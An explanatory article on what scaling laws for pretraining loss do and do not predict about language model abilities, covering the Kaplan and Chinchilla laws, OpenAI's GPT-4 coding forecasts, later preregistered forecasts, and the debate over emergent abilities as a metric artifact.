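# What falling pretraining loss does and does not tell us about a language model's abilities

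## What do the scaling laws for pretraining loss say?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it to predict the next piece of a document from the pieces before it, and its average error falls as they use more computation in training. When error is plotted against computation on logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. A laboratory can therefore train a set of small models, fit a line to their errors, and estimate the error of a far larger model before paying to train it. Researchers call the fitted formulas scaling laws.

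Almost everyone who wants a language model wants it for what it can do rather than for its prediction error. A software company, for example, wants to know whether the next model will write working code. Scaling laws forecast average error, and whether that forecast also helps predict abilities such as coding is a separate question. To answer it, we first need to know what the laws measure and what they leave out.

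### Tokens, loss and compute

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted about 1.4 tokens per word in their web text. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". This task is called next-token prediction. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole collection of text.

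The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct next token. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and a lower loss means better prediction. If a model assigns the correct token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 at three positions, the losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61 nats, and their average is 1.80. The third token accounts for 85% of the total. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

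Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.80 nats is a perplexity of about 6, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "She ordered a", for example. The lowest loss that any model could reach is called the irreducible loss.

Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A straight line, y = ax + b, has two, while Gopher, a model DeepMind described in 2021, has 280 billion. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make its prediction, and training uses about four more to work out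 how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

All the laws in this section concern base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. A base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with another quiz question, because web pages contain lists of them. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into one that answers. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, mentions two early examples, FLAN and T0. Their developers fine-tuned them on written instructions for many tasks and found that they then did better on tasks outside that training.

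### The 2020 law

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages. They varied model size, data and training length, and measured the loss on held-out text. When neither model size nor data was the bottleneck, the loss followed a power law in compute:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute, spent in the most efficient way, and C₀ is a constant of about 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations). At one petaflop-day the formula gives 2.66 nats. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which brings it to 2.37. A thousand times the compute multiplies it by 0.71, for 1.88. Every further factor of ten takes off the same 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. (The exponent that Kaplan and colleagues read directly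 off their runs, all at one batch size, was 0.057. They corrected it for the inefficiency of that batch size and recommend 0.050 for prediction.)

The regularity covered about eight orders of magnitude in compute and barely depended on the shape of the network. Deep, narrow models and shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters reached losses within a few percent of each other. This made the result very useful for planning large training runs.

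The paper acknowledges that its formula has limits. The formula has no floor, so it would eventually take the loss to zero, which cannot happen. Kaplan and colleagues also found that their laws for compute and data must contradict each other at around 10^4 petaflop-days and 1.7 nats, though the compute figure could be off by an order of magnitude. They concluded that the laws break down at or before that point. Gopher's training, a year later, already used compute of that order. The constants depend on the vocabulary and tokenization, so a loss of 1.9 nats is not comparable between laboratories that tokenize text differently. There was also no theory behind the curves, which Kaplan and colleagues thought made it hard to tell when to trust the predictions.

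### The 2022 law and its correction

Two years later a DeepMind team repeated the exercise with larger models and reached a different recommendation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They asked how best to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more data. One of their three methods was to fit a formula to the final losses:

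L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the irreducible loss, the second is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. Unlike the 2020 law, this one levels off. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) call the sum of the last two terms the reducible loss, the part that more training can still remove.

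The two papers disagreed about how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have scaled both by a little over three. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier team's use of one schedule for lowering the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) whatever the length of the run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), later work traced the disagreement to other choices of method as well, including whether to count the parameters that store the vocabulary and how carefully to tune the smallest models. Both teams had fitted smooth curves that described their own runs well, but developers who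 followed the earlier curves still built models that were too large for their data. A close fit therefore doesn't prove that the recommended division of compute is a good one.

The 2022 formula then needed a correction of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of the dots in one of the original paper's figures and fitted the same formula again. They got

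L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The difference had two causes. The paper rounded an exponent of 0.2849 to 0.28, and because D is so large, this inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped too early, as a member of the original team confirmed, which explained some implausibly narrow error bars. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. The refit resolved an inconsistency too. The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but the refit implies about 20, as do the team's other two methods.

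That ratio of 20 has become a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Many developers train a smaller model on far more data, since a small model takes less compute to run afterwards. The loss is still predictable in these cases. Gadre and colleagues fitted a law to models of up to 0.4 billion parameters and used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. That run took 300 times as much compute as all the fitted runs combined.

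Getting a trustworthy law from small runs takes more work than these successes suggest. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters after trying different numbers of training settings at each size. With 4 settings, no law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and it predicted the larger models accurately only with 256. Even then, they advise caution about extrapolating the numbers because small errors compound.

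### One comparison: Gopher and Chinchilla

The DeepMind team tested its conclusion by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla.

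Put into the printed formula, Gopher has a penalty of 0.05 nats for its size and 0.25 for its data, on top of the floor of 1.69, for a total of 1.99. It was a very large model short of text. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the first penalty to 0.08, but its extra data cuts the second to 0.16, and the total is 1.94. The other versions of the formula agree on which model comes out ahead and differ on by how much. (The gaps in the table are from unrounded values.)

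| Version of the formula | Irreducible loss | Gopher | Chinchilla | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 1.99 | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 1.97 | 1.92 | 0.05 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 0.03 |

A gap of 0.03 to 0.06 nats looks small. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random seed alone shifts the loss by roughly 0.02. The gap from the printed formula is under 3% of the total loss but nearly a fifth of the reducible loss. The gap from the refit is about a seventh of the reducible loss. Which percentage is the right one to use depends on where the floor is, and the two fits' estimates of the floor differ by 0.12 nats, more than twice the gap between the models.

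On tests the difference was anything but small. MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, on which random guessing gets 25%. Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. An average of 73 human forecasters, polled in 2021, had put the best score in the world at 63.4% for June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that in March 2022. Other tests moved by quite different amounts:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla | Change (points) |
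|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% | 0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 79.2% | 80.8% | +1.6 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% | +2.9 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% | +7.6 |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% | +10.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), no worked examples | 29.5% | 43.6% | +14.1 |

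The same difference in loss went with no change on one test and a 14-point gain on another. LAMBADA, which tests next-word prediction and so comes closest to what the models were trained to do, was among the tests where scores barely changed. The spread was wider within MMLU. Chinchilla gained 19 points in human sexuality and 18 in conceptual physics, but lost ground in four subjects: college mathematics (37.0% to 32.0%), econometrics (43.0% to 38.6%), moral scenarios (40.2% to 36.5%) and formal logic (35.7% to 33.3%). Both models were weak in all four, and a few points on a single subject may be noise. But Chinchilla also did worse on four of the 62 tasks in BIG-bench, a separate collection, including mathematical induction and logical arguments, even though the average rose from 54.4% to 65.1%.

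The formula does not convert a drop in loss, measured in nats, into a change in benchmark scores. Someone who knew in 2021 that Chinchilla's loss would be 0.06 nats lower than Gopher's could have inferred that Chinchilla would probably be the better model. They could not have used the law to predict that it would score 7.6 points higher on MMLU, or five points lower in college mathematics.

We also can't attribute the whole difference in scores to the loss gap that the formula predicts. Chinchilla used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) and a slightly different tokenizer and data mix, with books up from 27% to 30% of the training text and code from 3% to 4%. In a small-scale check, Hoffmann and colleagues found that changing the optimiser and storing the weights more precisely were together enough to improve the loss. They had only these two runs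 to compare at full scale.

### What the authors claimed about tasks

Neither paper presents its law as a forecast of abilities. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it would be important to investigate whether further improvement in the loss carries over to relevant language tasks. They also warned that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements." They compared this to economic growth, whose smooth total doesn't show which inventions produced it.

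"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives some evidence that the loss means something beyond the training set. It reports the loss of models trained only on one collection of web text when they were tested on books, Wikipedia and other web pages. As the models grew, the loss on these texts fell in parallel with the loss on the original web text, remaining somewhat higher by a roughly constant amount. This suggests that improvements carry over to other broad collections of ordinary text. The paper did not measure the loss on test questions with their correct answers, which are a much narrower kind of text.

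Hoffmann and colleagues went further by reporting test scores, and they took Chinchilla's lead on nearly every task as confirmation of their analysis. But the analysis had predicted only which model size would give the lowest loss for a given compute budget; they observed the task scores afterwards. Their measurements also show that an average loss can hide large differences between kinds of text. On the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part, but the improvement was about 16% on old books from Project Gutenberg, 11% on code from GitHub and 3% on a set of mathematics problems. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that some of this may be due to leakage, because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen the test passages. Chinchilla's training data also contained larger shares of books and code, which would help to lower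 its loss on those parts. A forecaster who knows only the average loss would have trouble accounting for either effect.

Rae and colleagues had already given a reason to expect uneven improvement. They wrote that next-token prediction is "only an approximation to any specific goal or application", because the model has to predict all of the text and a user cares about only some of it. In the three-token example above, the average loss is the same whichever token holds the answer to the question. Across the 152 tasks they tested the Gopher models on, scale helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and spotting toxic language, and less with logic and mathematics, where Chinchilla later did worse than Gopher on some tasks.

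So a forecast that starts from compute and ends with an ability, such as writing working code, has to pass through several inferences:

1. From training compute to loss on general text. Given a fixed recipe (the same data mixture, architecture, tokenizer and tuning rules), small runs predict this well.
2. From loss on general text to loss on the text of the task, here correct programs. The second can fall faster or slower than the first, as the figures from the Pile suggest.
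3. From loss on the task's text to a test score. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a slightly higher probability for each correct token may or may not be enough to change the result.
4. From the base model's test score to what people can do with the model after post-training, when it has learned to follow instructions and may have much more time to work on each problem.

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 establish only the first of these inferences. OpenAI's advance predictions for GPT-4 were an early public attempt at the third.

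## What did OpenAI predict about GPT-4's coding ability, and how well did it hold?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts the company made while GPT-4 was still training. One was of the model's loss on a body of program code, and the other was of how often it would solve certain programming problems. OpenAI based both on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

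Engineers can retrain a small model many times to tune its settings, but a run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat that way. OpenAI therefore wanted training methods that behaved predictably at every size, and it made forecasts mainly to check that it had them. A final loss well above the forecast would have given the engineers reason to suspect a fault in the run. OpenAI also argued that having some idea of a model's capabilities before training would improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. Loss is not much help with those decisions, so the company tried to forecast a test result as well.

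### The loss forecast

For the loss, OpenAI fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute, c is the irreducible loss, and b is a negative number, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The small models were trained with the same methods as GPT-4, which used at least 10,000 times as much compute as the largest of them. In Gadre and colleagues' test, this extrapolation ratio was 300. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began and says it used no partial results from the run. It describes the accuracy as high but gives no numerical error.

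An extrapolation this long depends heavily on c, the floor on the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest small model has a loss of 2.0 and that ten times the compute would reduce it by about 11%. A power law with no floor predicts a loss of 1.26 for a model with 10,000 times the compute. A curve with a floor of 1.0, and the same height and slope at the largest small model, predicts 1.40. Yet the two curves stay within 0.07 of each other for smaller runs with at least a hundredth of that model's compute. Telling them apart requires measurements with very little noise, and OpenAI chose to look at loss partly because it is less noisy than other measures.

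The test text was OpenAI's internal codebase, which is large and was not in the training data. Public tests are more likely to be included by accident, and OpenAI left the BIG-bench collection out of its reported results after finding parts of it in GPT-4's training data. Using code also brought the forecast closer to coding ability, because OpenAI could fit the curve directly to the loss on code instead of guessing how that loss would follow the loss on general text. The forecast still didn't show how lower loss on code would translate into working programs.

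### The HumanEval forecast

HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI researchers published in 2021. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, then writes the rest. A computer runs the finished program against tests. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests.

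OpenAI found that pass rates roughly followed

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. To get the left-hand side, one takes the logarithm of the model's pass rate on each problem, averages over the problems and reverses the sign. A model that always solved every problem would get zero. This is a direct prediction, because it goes from compute to a task score with no forecast of the loss in between. The models in the fit used at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended and states that it used only information available before training began.

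Under the formula, the pass rate can change a lot while the fitted quantity falls steadily. Suppose α = 0.5 and k = 0.2, which are invented values, and compute is measured as a fraction of the target model's. Each tenfold increase in compute then reduces the right-hand side by 37%. At 1/100,000 of the target's compute, the right-hand side is 5.0, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 0.7%. At 1/1,000 it is 2.0, which corresponds to 14%, and at full compute it is 0.5, which corresponds to 61%.

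The left-hand side also closely resembles the pretraining loss. Both average a negative log probability, but the pretraining loss uses the probability of a single token, while this measure uses the probability of a whole correct program. The resemblance makes a power law more plausible, but OpenAI did not derive one. It observed the pattern on the problems it could measure and hypothesized that it holds for the rest. It also noted that performance on a single problem occasionally gets worse with scale, so the smooth curve describes groups of problems, not each problem within them.

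### What the average measures

Averaging the logarithms of the pass rates amounts to taking their geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time. The ordinary mean of its pass rates is 45.5%, and the geometric mean is about 9.5%. If the lower pass rate doubles to 2%, the ordinary mean rises only to 46%, but the geometric mean rises to 13.4%. Raising the higher pass rate from 90% to 100% instead would raise the ordinary mean more, to 50.5%, and the geometric mean less, to 10%.

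This sensitivity to rare successes is useful to forecasters. If a small model goes from solving a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts to once in 1,000, the ordinary mean barely changes, but the logarithm of the success rate rises by 2.3, as much as it would if the rate rose from 10% to 100%.

A user who wants working code will care more about the ordinary mean, which can't be calculated from the geometric mean without knowing how the pass rates are spread. Two problems with pass rates of 9.5% each have the same geometric mean as the pair above, but their ordinary mean is 9.5% instead of 45.5%. OpenAI reports the usual HumanEval score, an ordinary mean, as 67.0% for GPT-4 and 48.1% for its predecessor GPT-3.5, but it published no forecast of GPT-4's score.

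### Which problems counted

If a model never solves a problem, the logarithm of its pass rate is minus infinity, and so is any average that includes it. OpenAI therefore restricted the analysis to sets of problems and models in which every model solved every problem at least once, given "some large sample budget" whose size it did not state. A model with a true pass rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of solving nothing in 1,000 attempts. With 10,000 attempts it would succeed about ten times, which still leaves an uncertainty of roughly a third in the estimated pass rate.

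OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, about 9% of the set. It split the other 149 into six difficulty groups based on how the smaller models had done on them, and made a prediction for each group. If the groups were equal in size, each held about 25 problems.

Because of this selection, the forecast covered only problems that the small models in the fit already solved occasionally, so it was about how much more reliably GPT-4 would solve them. The method can't produce a forecast for a problem that no small model has ever solved. This is a serious gap for safety forecasting, because advance warning matters most for abilities that the small models lack altogether.

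The selection could also bias the estimates. Suppose a small model has a true pass rate of 0.01% on a problem and researchers sample 1,000 programs. Nine times out of ten, the model solves nothing and the problem drops out of the analysis. If the model succeeds once, the problem stays in with an estimated pass rate of 0.1%, ten times too high. Small models then look better than they are, so the fitted curve is too flat and the forecast for the large model is too low. Drawing enough samples would make the effect negligible, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI drew enough.

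### How close the predictions came

OpenAI published only one chart of its HumanEval predictions, covering the third-easiest group of problems, and calls the predictions for that group "very accurate". It says its predictions for the other five groups did almost as well, with the main exception of the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. It gives no error figure for any group and doesn't explain the shortfall.

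The missed prediction on the easiest problems may be less serious than it sounds, because a single low pass rate can dominate the measure when nearly all the others are close to 100%. If GPT-4 solved each of 25 problems 98% of the time, the average negative logarithm of the pass rate would be 0.020. If one of those problems had an ambiguous description and GPT-4 solved it only 20% of the time, the average would rise to 0.084, about four times as high, although the mean pass rate would fall only to 95%. GPT-4 may instead have done noticeably worse than expected on many easy problems, and only the pass rates for individual problems would show which happened.

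I think a fair reading gives OpenAI real credit here.

OpenAI committed to six predictions before GPT-4 was finished, extrapolating across at least a 1,000-fold increase in compute, and it reports that most of them held up well. Many published scaling laws, by contrast, describe models that already existed when the researchers chose the formula, so they could drop formulas that failed. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that a developer who controls how the model is trained and picks a suitable measure can forecast some abilities from compute.

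This evidence comes from one model, though, and the six groups are not independent tests, because anything unusual about GPT-4 would affect all of them. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the result either. The company withheld the model's size, training compute and dataset, citing competition and safety, and its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The report omits the fitted constants and the underlying pass rates, and OpenAI does not state where it registered the predictions.

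HumanEval also covers only a small part of programming. GPT-4's results on harder coding tests were much weaker, and OpenAI published no forecast for any of the scores in this table:

| Coding test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| LeetCode, easy problems | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| LeetCode, medium problems | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| LeetCode, hard problems | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
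| Codeforces (competition rating) | 260 | 392 |

Both Codeforces ratings are below the 5th percentile of human competitors. (GPT-4's HumanEval score is for the base model, and its other scores are for the model after post-training.) OpenAI's exam results were just as uneven. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile and GPT-4 around the 90th. But both models got 2 out of 5 in AP English Language, and GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10 mathematics contest, with 30 out of 150 compared to 36.

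### A task where the trend reversed

OpenAI acknowledged that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict" and gave the example of a task called Hindsight Neglect. The model reads a description of a bet, including the odds and the outcome, and must say whether the person was right to take it. The answer should depend on the odds, so someone who wins a bet with terrible odds was still wrong to take it. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse.

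Among OpenAI's earlier models, accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell as size increased, so extrapolating from them would have wrongly predicted a further drop for GPT-4. GPT-4 reversed the trend, though OpenAI did not claim to have predicted this. The comparison is less controlled than the one for HumanEval because the smaller models include ada, babbage and curie, from the older GPT-3 family. Differences in data and training may therefore explain part of the reversal.

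### An outsider's forecast

A month before GPT-4's release, an outside forecaster with only public information published a prediction of its score on MMLU. The forecaster guessed GPT-4's compute, used that to estimate a loss of 1.87 nats per word, and then used a straight line through earlier models' losses and MMLU scores to predict a score of 79.4%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The previous record was 75.2%, so the forecaster correctly predicted that GPT-4 would beat it, but predicted less than 40% of the improvement.

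In a retrospective after the release, the forecaster calculated an error of 8.1% of the true score and called the prediction fairly accurate. A commenter objected that it makes more sense to count mistakes when scores are near the top of the scale. The forecast implied that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, but it got 13.6% wrong, about a third fewer. The commenter had the better argument. If a model scored 99% and the forecast was 91%, the forecaster's measure would also give an error of only 8%, even though the forecast predicted nine times as many mistakes as the model made.

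Part of the error probably came from the compute estimate. The forecaster had assumed 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while a later outside estimate was about 2.2 × 10^25, roughly four times as much. The retrospective also compared the predicted loss with GPT-4's loss on the codebase, which it read from OpenAI's chart as 1.2 bits per word and converted to 1.73 nats. The correct conversion is 0.83 nats, since one bit is 0.69 nats. Even with that correction, a loss on private code can't confirm a forecast for general text, so the method's intermediate loss estimate remains untested.

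OpenAI knew its own training recipe and compute, and could train as many small models as it wanted. The outside forecaster had none of these advantages, but tried to predict a headline score, which is harder and more useful.

### Forecasts after GPT-4

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. It does not appear to have published such predictions for any later model, though it may have made them privately. In November 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called predicting GPT-5's new skills before training "a fun guessing game", according to Thompson's timeline of statements about the GPT models.

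OpenAI had no obvious occasion for a new forecast until 2025. As tmychow points out in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, every model OpenAI released in the two years after GPT-4 was smaller. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the first larger one. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4.5 System Card* that it was "still exploring its capabilities". In a comment quoted in *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, the company also said that new capabilities come with every order of magnitude of compute, without specifying which ones. Mark Chen of OpenAI told the journalist Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 was "the point that lies at that next order of magnitude". He may well have been right, but he said so after the result was in, and outsiders have no published prediction to compare it with.

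Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* collects excerpts from a recorded talk in which OpenAI staff discussed the model's training. One speaker described the test loss as predictable and added that lower loss means greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". The staff also said that OpenAI's internal codebase was still the best held-out text it had. These are informal comments in a machine-made transcript, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that OpenAI could not yet account for abilities as confidently as it predicted loss. Its next major model, GPT-5, made forecasts from total compute harder to use. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5 probably took less training compute because OpenAI had prioritized post-training.

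Meta also reported in 2024 that it had predicted its largest Llama 3 model's score on a set of school science questions. The clearest public record of a loss forecast comes from Marin, which develops models in the open. Its Delphi models, released in 2026, range from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The smaller ones test different ways to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and training tokens. One of them, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, has nearly as many parameters as tokens. Marin registered a forecast for the largest run, with 25 billion parameters and about 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss at an extrapolation ratio of 300.

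Marin then tried a different architecture, a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, described a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for any one token. The team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before launch, and the run's final loss was lower. That is a better result than predicted, but it is still a forecasting error, and the size of the error matters more than its direction when judging the method. Both Marin runs used about 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of Chinchilla's training compute.

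Marin has also forecast scores on HumanEval, MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but its model card gives an error only for the loss forecast. HumanEval no longer separates the strongest models (Epoch AI, a research institute, lists a score of 99% for OpenAI's o4-mini), though it is still hard for models of Marin's size. Models trained with less than about 10^21 FLOP score near chance on such tests even while the probabilities they give to correct answers improve smoothly, so Marin fits its scaling law to the probabilities and then converts them to scores.

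## How can a steadily falling loss produce a jumpy test score?

Marin's smallest models show a pattern that drew wide attention in 2022. As developers trained larger models, scores on some tests stayed near chance level (the score from random guessing) and then rose steeply, even though pretraining loss fell smoothly throughout. A forecaster who had tested only the small models would have seen no progress to extrapolate. The pattern is largely due to how tests convert a model's probabilities into scores, which differs between answers the model writes out and answers it picks from a list.

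### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases from earlier research and calls an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Many of the cases use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question of the same kind.

On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, for example, OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models score close to zero, but scores rise sharply at 13 billion parameters (about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute). Scores for Google's LaMDA models rise at about 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, models from the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less do no better than guessing, while the largest model in each family, at 3 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, scores far above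 chance.

Sudden rises in test scores have surprised people who knew the models well. Even the largest GPT-3 model, when given one solved example, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times as much compute.

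Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 tasks from BIG-bench by hand. They listed 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly and 45 as staying at chance for every model, and the other 40 fit none of these groups. The tasks stuck at chance included program synthesis and a Python programming challenge, so in 2022 a forecaster interested in code would have had no trend to extend on either task.

The size at which an ability appears can differ between model families. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models had failed, though it had fewer parameters and less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

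Some of the suddenness also comes from large gaps in compute between the models tested. In the Gopher family that Wei and colleagues plotted, the largest model used 43 times as much compute as the next largest. The smaller of the two scores about 25% on MMLU and the larger 60%. Without a model in between, nobody can tell from these points whether the score jumped or climbed steadily.

Wei and colleagues checked whether the small models were improving in ways the scores didn't show. They took six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA models scored near chance up to about 10^22 FLOP and measured the loss on the correct answers. On all six, the loss fell over the range where the scores were flat. But they couldn't tell from this why the scores eventually rose, or at what size to expect the rise.

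### When every token has to be right

Many tests use exact-match scoring, where an answer earns a point only if all of it is correct. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^10, which is about 35% for p = 0.90, 60% for p = 0.95 and 90% for p = 0.99. Raising per-token accuracy from 90% to 99% therefore raises the score by about 55 points.

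In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this calculation to offer an alternative explanation of emergence. They started from the loss. If the loss on an answer's tokens is L nats per token, the probability of each correct token is roughly e^(−L), and the probability of ten in a row is e^(−10L). The table applies this to an invented series of models, each with half the loss of the one before:

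| Loss per token (nats) | Chance that one token is right | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 0.2 | 78% |

The first two models would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions, and the third would probably get one or two right. Yet the second model makes 2.5 fewer mistakes per answer than the first, the largest improvement in the table. By the time the score starts to climb, most of the reduction in errors has already happened.

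The calculation also implies that models should master short answers before long ones. At 82% per token, a three-token answer is right 55% of the time and a ten-token answer only 14%. This fits GPT-3's record in arithmetic, where addition and subtraction with four or five digits became possible only in the 175-billion-parameter model, which used about 14 times as much compute as the one that first managed three digits. (Longer sums may be harder in other ways too.)

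The formula assumes that tokens are independent and have the same error rate, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is only an approximation. For example, a model that begins a program with the wrong approach is likely to get many later tokens wrong. The formula still helps to explain the curve that OpenAI used for HumanEval. Under these assumptions, the negative logarithm of the pass rate is the loss per token times the length of the answer. If that loss follows a power law with no floor, so does the negative logarithm of the pass rate.

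### Changing the metric

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four publicly available sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the correct answer had four or five digits, accuracy followed the usual pattern, staying flat and then rising steeply as the models grew. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. This distance shrank smoothly as the models grew. Since only the scoring had changed, the difference must have come from the scoring.

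In a second experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues kept accuracy as the measure but generated more test questions. Even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula implies. These are good tests of the mechanism, but four models are too few to say much about how predictable the curve is, and they did not forecast the score of a model they had not yet tested.

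They also looked at which metrics produced the emergent abilities in BIG-bench. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of emergence. Of the cases Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade awards a point if the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common those metrics are. If most BIG-bench tasks use them, most cases of emergence would appear under them whatever the cause. Comparing metrics on the same tasks is more convincing. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown emergence, and the sharp rises disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

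The researchers also created emergence on purpose. They trained small image networks of different sizes to recognise handwritten digits, and accuracy on single digits rose smoothly with network size. When they gave credit only for getting a whole set of digits right, the ability appeared to emerge suddenly as the networks got larger.

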